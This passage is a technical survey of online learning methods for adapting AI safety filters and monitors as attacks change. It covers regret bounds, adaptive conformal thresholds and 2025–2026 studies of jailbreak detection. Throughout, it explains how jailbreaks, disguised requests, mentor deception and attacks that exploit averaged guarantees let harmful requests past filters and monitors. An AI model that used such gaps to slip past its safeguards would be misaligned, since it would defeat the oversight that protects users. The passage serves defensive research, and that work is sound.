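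Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. For a horizon of 10,000, the regret is of order $10{,}000^{3/4}=1{,}000$ and the number of delegations is of order $10{,}000^{1/4}=10$. That is far fewer delegations than in the mentor models, but the regret bound has a large factor that depends on the number of hypotheses. With four hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is at least 16, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The regret bound is then vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 68,000. The method also needs a finite number of states, whereas the mentor models allow infinitely many.

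The requirement that the advisor never lose long-term value is strict when a disaster could strike in any round until somebody prevents it. Every delay then loses value, so the advisor would already have to know the quickest way to prevent the disaster. A variant of the model therefore divides states into safe and dangerous, and allows the advisor some losses in the dangerous states.

In one example, preventing a disaster requires a plan of n yes-or-no steps that the advisor can recognise but cannot find in time. If the disaster becomes rarer at a suitable rate as n grows, the advisor alone almost certainly fails, while the learner's chance of failure is of order $n^{-1/4}$. This models a system that averts a danger its overseers couldn't, provided that one of the system's hypotheses describes the world correctly.

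### If the mentor changes

Both mentor papers allow the payoffs to change from round to round but assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so that the same input always gets the same answer. In practice the answers change, for example when one moderator replaces another.

Suppose the company uses the simple rule of asking the mentor only when the remaining filters disagree, and the mentor at first decides like the moderate filter. After at most three questions, only that filter is left. If the mentor later starts deciding like the cautious filter, the learner won't detect the change, because with one filter left it never asks again. It will keep letting through every request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

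The general algorithm keeps asking the mentor at random, but it recovers slowly, like Hedge after any change. Suppose it asks in one round out of ten, one request in ten scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and the mentor changes after 5,000 of 10,000 decisions. By then, about 50 random questions about requests in that range have counted against the cautious filter. The filter needs about 50 in its favour to catch up, which takes the remaining 5,000 decisions. During that time, the learner lets through about 500 requests that the mentor would now refuse.

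The distance test doesn't catch these mistakes, because the learner has old answers to similar requests and treats the new requests as familiar. The test also no longer limits how bad each mistake can be. The limit of L times the distance applies to the mentor's current policy at two inputs, but the stored answer came from a policy the mentor has abandoned. Copying one old answer could therefore carry any risk of catastrophe, up to certainty.

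Fixed Share would let the weights recover faster, but it would leave the stored answers out of date. The rates would also get worse, because they rely on one policy matching the mentor in every round, which keeps the number of mistakes very low. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that the usual regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$, which hold without such a policy, are too weak for their result on irreversible dynamics.

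If the company announces each change, the learner can discard its stored answers and start again. In the model that covers only catastrophe, the guarantee then applies to each stretch between changes. With inputs in one dimension and ten evenly spaced changes, the 2025 bound on extra risk becomes about 20 times larger, but the number of questions only about 1.8 times larger. The simple rule for four filters needs at most three new questions after each change.

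A change for the worse is harder to handle because both guarantees are relative to the mentor, just as the guarantees for a trusted baseline were relative to that baseline. If attackers find a request that deceives the mentor, the learner will get the wrong answer when it asks for help, and may then apply that answer to similar requests without asking again.

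## Safety filters facing new attacks

The running example uses invented changes, but three studies from 2025 measured how language model filters cope with real or realistic ones. The size of the problem depends heavily on how new the attack is.

### Slow decay

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They included only jailbreaks written by hand that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic, which the researchers created by drawing ten a day from a set of 76 found in archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The draws favoured those with many votes or fast-growing support. Most of the other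 jailbreaks come from internet forums, and the harmless prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks, rising from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent in nine months, or about 0.14 percentage points a week. Weekly retraining can keep up with that pace and, surprisingly, may not need new human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected when the detector wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts.

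| Detector | One month of labelled data at the start | One week of labelled data at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

Regret bounds do not cover the last row, because they assume that the learner receives the true losses. A detector that misses a jailbreak labels it harmless, so the log shows no mistake and the next version may learn to miss it too. If the company used the moderate filter's own decisions to label the log, that filter would have a total loss of zero whatever it let through, and Hedge would converge on it.

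Self-labelling worked here because each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. With one week of labelled data and monthly retraining, the detection rate was only 95.6 per cent, hardly better than with no retraining. When Piet and colleagues trained only the model's final layer on the model's own labels, it performed slightly worse than with no retraining.

The self-trained detector also misses most attacks that are entirely new. Against two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset, it caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second detector caught 51 and 79 per cent. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried, tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It can detect unfamiliar attacks because it tests what a prompt does rather than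 how it is worded, but it can't examine an attack until the model has produced a harmful answer.

The slow decay may not hold for current traffic. Piet and colleagues used data from 2023, treated votes on a website as a proxy for actual use, and assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it.

### Sudden failure

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured a more abrupt change by disguising 100 harmful requests in three ways that were not in the training data of LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter. The filter stopped 72 per cent of the plain requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 per cent under the three disguises. The underlying requests were the same, so the drop came from their form alone. With 100 prompts behind each figure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12 per cent is roughly 7 to 20 per cent.

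If all of a company's filters fail against the same disguise, the company needs a new policy. AdaptiveGuard produces one by updating a small language model with 137 million parameters:

1. The filter compares each prompt's internal representation with those of the safe and unsafe prompts it was trained on.
2. If the prompt is far from both groups, the filter marks it as unfamiliar.
3. Unfamiliar prompts trigger an update that changes only a small part of the model, so that it keeps most of what it already knows.

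In tests, the filter marked 95.5 per cent of the new jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8 per cent of the prompts it marked were in fact new jailbreaks. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, though the slowest case took 38. LlamaGuard, updated in the same setting, needed a median of four. After all updates, AdaptiveGuard still had a median F1 score of 85 per cent on familiar prompts, against 80 per cent for LlamaGuard. (The F1 score combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

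Even with only two update steps, the total loss depends on how many harmful requests get through before and between them. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect substitute for a label, because a harmless request in a new language or format may be as far from the training data as an attack.

### Attackers who adjust

In both of these tests, the attacks came from a prepared collection. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) instead had people attack the defences in an online game. They collected 279,000 attempts and combined them with data from ordinary users, since a defence can be hard to beat simply because it makes the application useless. They found that defences built into the model, such as instructions in its system prompt, can make it less helpful even when it blocks nothing, a loss that counting wrong refusals would not measure.

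The strategies that worked included using adaptive defences, combining several defences, and restricting what the application is for. But players respond to the defence they face, so, as in any reactive environment, replaying the log can't show how another defence would have performed. The players were also there to play a game, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of how often real users attack.

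### A threshold that corrects itself

The company could also keep one filter and adjust its threshold as errors come in. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for doing this, with a guarantee that holds for every sequence of data. Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for prediction sets, which are ranges of values that should contain the true answer a given share of the time, but it also applies to a filter.

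Suppose the company will tolerate 5 per cent of harmful requests getting through, so the target α is 0.05. It has a list of the risk scores of past harmful requests. The filter's threshold is the score that a fraction $a_t$ of this list falls below, and $a_t$ is called the level. A higher level makes the filter more permissive. Below 0 the filter refuses everything, and above 1 it allows everything. Counting only harmful requests, let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if request t gets through and 0 if the filter stops it. The update is

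$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. Each miss then lowers the level by 0.00475 and each catch raises it by 0.00025, so one miss outweighs 19 catches.

The proof takes two steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it drops below 0, the filter refuses everything, makes no misses, and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, every harmful request gets through and the level falls. One update changes it by less than γ, so it can't go further than that beyond either end.
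2. Adding up the updates gives $a_{T+1}=a_1+\gamma\sum_t(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$. Since $a_{T+1}$ lies in a fixed range, the sum can't grow with T. Dividing by γT gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(a_1,1-a_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a starting level of 0.05 and 10,000 harmful requests, the right-hand side is about 0.019, so between 3.1 and 6.9 per cent of the requests get through. Step 2 gives a tighter upper limit, because the level can fall only from 0.05 to −0.005, which allows at most 11 misses above the target of 500. The level can rise much further than it can fall, so the number of misses can be further below the target than above it, and lies between 309 and 511.

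Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on predictions of stock market volatility. Over two-year windows, its coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target, while a fixed rule's coverage fell far below it for some shares, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

### What the average hides

A filter can let through a long run of harmful requests without breaking the guarantee. Suppose attackers first send 3,800 harmful requests that score higher than anything on the company's list. The filter catches them all, and its level climbs from 0.05 to 1. The attackers then switch to requests that score lower than anything on the list, and 211 in a row get through before the level falls below 0. Over the whole period, 5.3 per cent of harmful requests get through, which is very close to the target.

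A filter can meet the target without using the risk scores. If it refuses 19 harmful requests and lets the twentieth through, whatever they contain, its error rate is 5 per cent. Gibbs and Candès discuss a similar criticism by Bastani and colleagues, that the rule may reach its target by alternating between being too strict and too permissive, so that the errors cancel. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream.

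An average can also hide differences between groups. In an example from *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* (2024), a related method for outlining tumours in images from two sources met its overall target for missed tumour tissue by doing well on one source and badly on the other. A safety filter could likewise meet its overall target by doing well in one language and badly in another. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, look for a certificate that holds at every round of a single deployment, because an operator with a fixed error budget can't wait for a long-run average.

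The rule as described needs to know which refused requests were harmful. The upper limit on misses can do without this, which helps in the apple-tasting case. Let t count all requests and count an error only when a harmful one gets through, so that every refusal counts as zero. If the company caps the level at 1, the same argument shows that at most

$$\alpha T+\frac{a_1}{\gamma}+1$$

harmful requests get through. With a target and starting level of 0.001, that is 11 in 10,000, whatever the attackers do. But this comes at a high price. If the first request is a miss, the level drops to about −0.004 and then rises by only 0.000005 per request, so the filter refuses the next 799 requests, harmless or not. The bound does nothing to limit wrong refusals.

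### Exponential weights over step sizes

The best step size depends on how quickly attacks change. If a new attack scores below everything on the list and the level is 0.05, a filter with a step size of 0.0005 misses 106 requests before it starts refusing everything. With a step size of 0.005 it misses 11, and with 0.05 it misses 2. But a larger step size makes the level swing more when nothing has changed.

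In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) treat the choice of step size as a problem of choosing among experts. They run k copies of the rule, each with its own step size, and give every copy a weight. In terms of the filter, each round works like this:

1. Draw a copy with probability proportional to its weight, and use its level.
2. Once the request turns out to be harmful, work out $b_t$, the highest level at which the filter would still have stopped it.
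3. Give a copy with level a the loss $\alpha(b_t-a)$ if it was stricter than necessary and $(1-\alpha)(a-b_t)$ if it was too permissive. This is called the pinball loss.
4. Update the weights by Fixed Share, using these losses.
5. Update every copy's level with its own step size.

The step sizes take the place of policies, and the learner has full feedback because $b_t$ determines the loss of every copy, even those it didn't use. With a target of 5 per cent, the loss for being too permissive is 19 times the loss for being too strict by the same amount. Gibbs and Candès also show that the original update is gradient descent on the pinball loss, which connects it to the methods for drifting settings described earlier.

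An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues weights the copies by their entire past performance, so it can be slow to react to an abrupt change, as Hedge can.

Gibbs and Candès prove small regret on every stretch of a given length, but small regret in pinball loss can still allow poor filtering. With eight copies, the earlier interval bound for Fixed Share allows a regret of about 48 over 500 harmful requests. Suppose $b_t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best copy stays at the ideal level. Refusing everything for all 500 requests would then add only about 0.6 to the loss, so the bound doesn't rule it out. Allowing everything adds much more loss per request, but the bound would still permit it for about 107 requests. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts and found that it adapted well, but the threshold doesn't affect those data.

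### Monitors that work without labels

Both versions of adaptive conformal inference need prompt feedback about errors. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that labels for safety classifiers usually don't arrive in real time, so a company may discover a failure only days or weeks later. Leong's monitor therefore compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two samples' shares of scores below the same value.

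Across 800 test streams, with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 86.8 per cent of the changes while raising no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 requests. The changes were large and artificial, switching from mostly harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. An attack that makes up only 5 per cent of traffic can widen the gap between two samples of scores by at most 0.05, while chance alone produces a gap of 0.19 between samples of 100 about once in 20 comparisons. The monitor also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

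Leong sets the alarm threshold by simulation and does not prove a limit on false alarms over unlimited time. After an alarm, a second component is meant to restore the classifier's error rate by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. This method would have a guarantee if the correct weights were known, but Leong has to estimate them and calls the result a heuristic. The estimation failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. On one kind of change, simplifying the representations beforehand raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another.

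In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a monitor whose alarm threshold never changes. "Online" here means that the monitor checks an answer while the model is still writing it. A second model scores the text for safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below the threshold. The company sets the threshold on labelled examples before release. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent with 999 safe examples, it picks the highest threshold that flags no more than 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate on later safe answers is then at most 5 per cent, on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability instead of on average, and the same method can limit misses if the company sets the threshold on unsafe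 examples.

The guarantee assumes that the examples and later traffic are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution. A new attack breaks this assumption for misses but leaves the limit on false alarms intact, because that limit depends only on safe answers. The false-alarm limit can therefore hold while every new attack succeeds. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar limit for thresholds set on safe inputs and notes that this limit does not bound the rate of missed unsafe inputs. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the filter caught close to 100 per cent of harmful outputs when the scoring model had been trained for the same kind of data. With the general-purpose Llama Guard, the share caught stayed below 80 per cent on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers.

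Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *OSCS*, aim to limit false acceptance without any examples of attacks. They explain the quantity in a related method for fixed batches, *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It is the expected share of malicious inputs among those that the filter accepts. SAFER estimates how likely an input with score w is to be clean from the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_c\,\rho_c(w)}{\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)},$$

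where $\pi_c$ is the share of clean traffic, $\rho_c$ is the density of scores among clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{mix}}$ is their density in all traffic. If 90 per cent of traffic is clean and the densities at some score are 0.5 and 0.6, an input with that score is clean with probability 0.75. SAFER accepts the cleanest-looking inputs first and stops when the estimated malicious share reaches the target. OSCS makes its decisions one at a time and updates its density estimate as inputs arrive.

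According to its abstract, *OSCS* keeps its false acceptance rate below the target, apart from an excess that vanishes "under mild conditions". SAFER's theorem, for example, assumes independent draws from a fixed mixture of clean and malicious inputs, smooth score densities, and malicious scores that are clearly separated from clean ones. An attacker who keeps changing methods breaks the first assumption, and one who imitates harmless requests breaks the last. Even when all three hold, the excess shrinks slowly. With the smoothest densities the theorem covers and all constants set to 1, each of its two terms is about 0.3 for 10,000 inputs.

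A filter can also reach a low false acceptance rate without blocking any attacks. If 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious and the filter accepts everything, the rate is 1 per cent. The company would also have to limit the share of attacks that get through. The experiments cover both jailbreaks and hidden triggers planted during training. The code that huzr1999 published for OSCS runs the hidden-trigger experiments on small text classifiers, with streams of 20,000 inputs.

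### Hedge with measured error rates

None of the retraining experiments or monitors uses Hedge or Fixed Share to choose among several safety filters. The error rates in *JailbreaksOverTime* nevertheless show what a regret bound could be worth in practice. Suppose a company can't decide between the detector that never changes and the one that retrains weekly on its own labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they miss 4.2 and 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks. If every mistake counts as 1 and these rates hold for the whole dataset of about 23,550 prompts, the losses are:

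| Detector | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 164 | 20 | 183 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 12 | 20 | 31 |

Hedge's standard bound for two policies is a regret of about 90, so the company's expected loss would be at most 122. That is less than the fixed detector's loss but nearly four times the retrained detector's. The small-loss bound is much more useful because both detectors are right most of the time. With a learning rate of 1, which can be chosen without forecasting the losses, the expected loss is at most 51.

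Both figures require a true label for every prompt. If reviewers labeled only a random tenth of the prompts and the company learned from those labels alone, the audit bound on regret would be about 571, more than three times the total loss of the detector that never changes.
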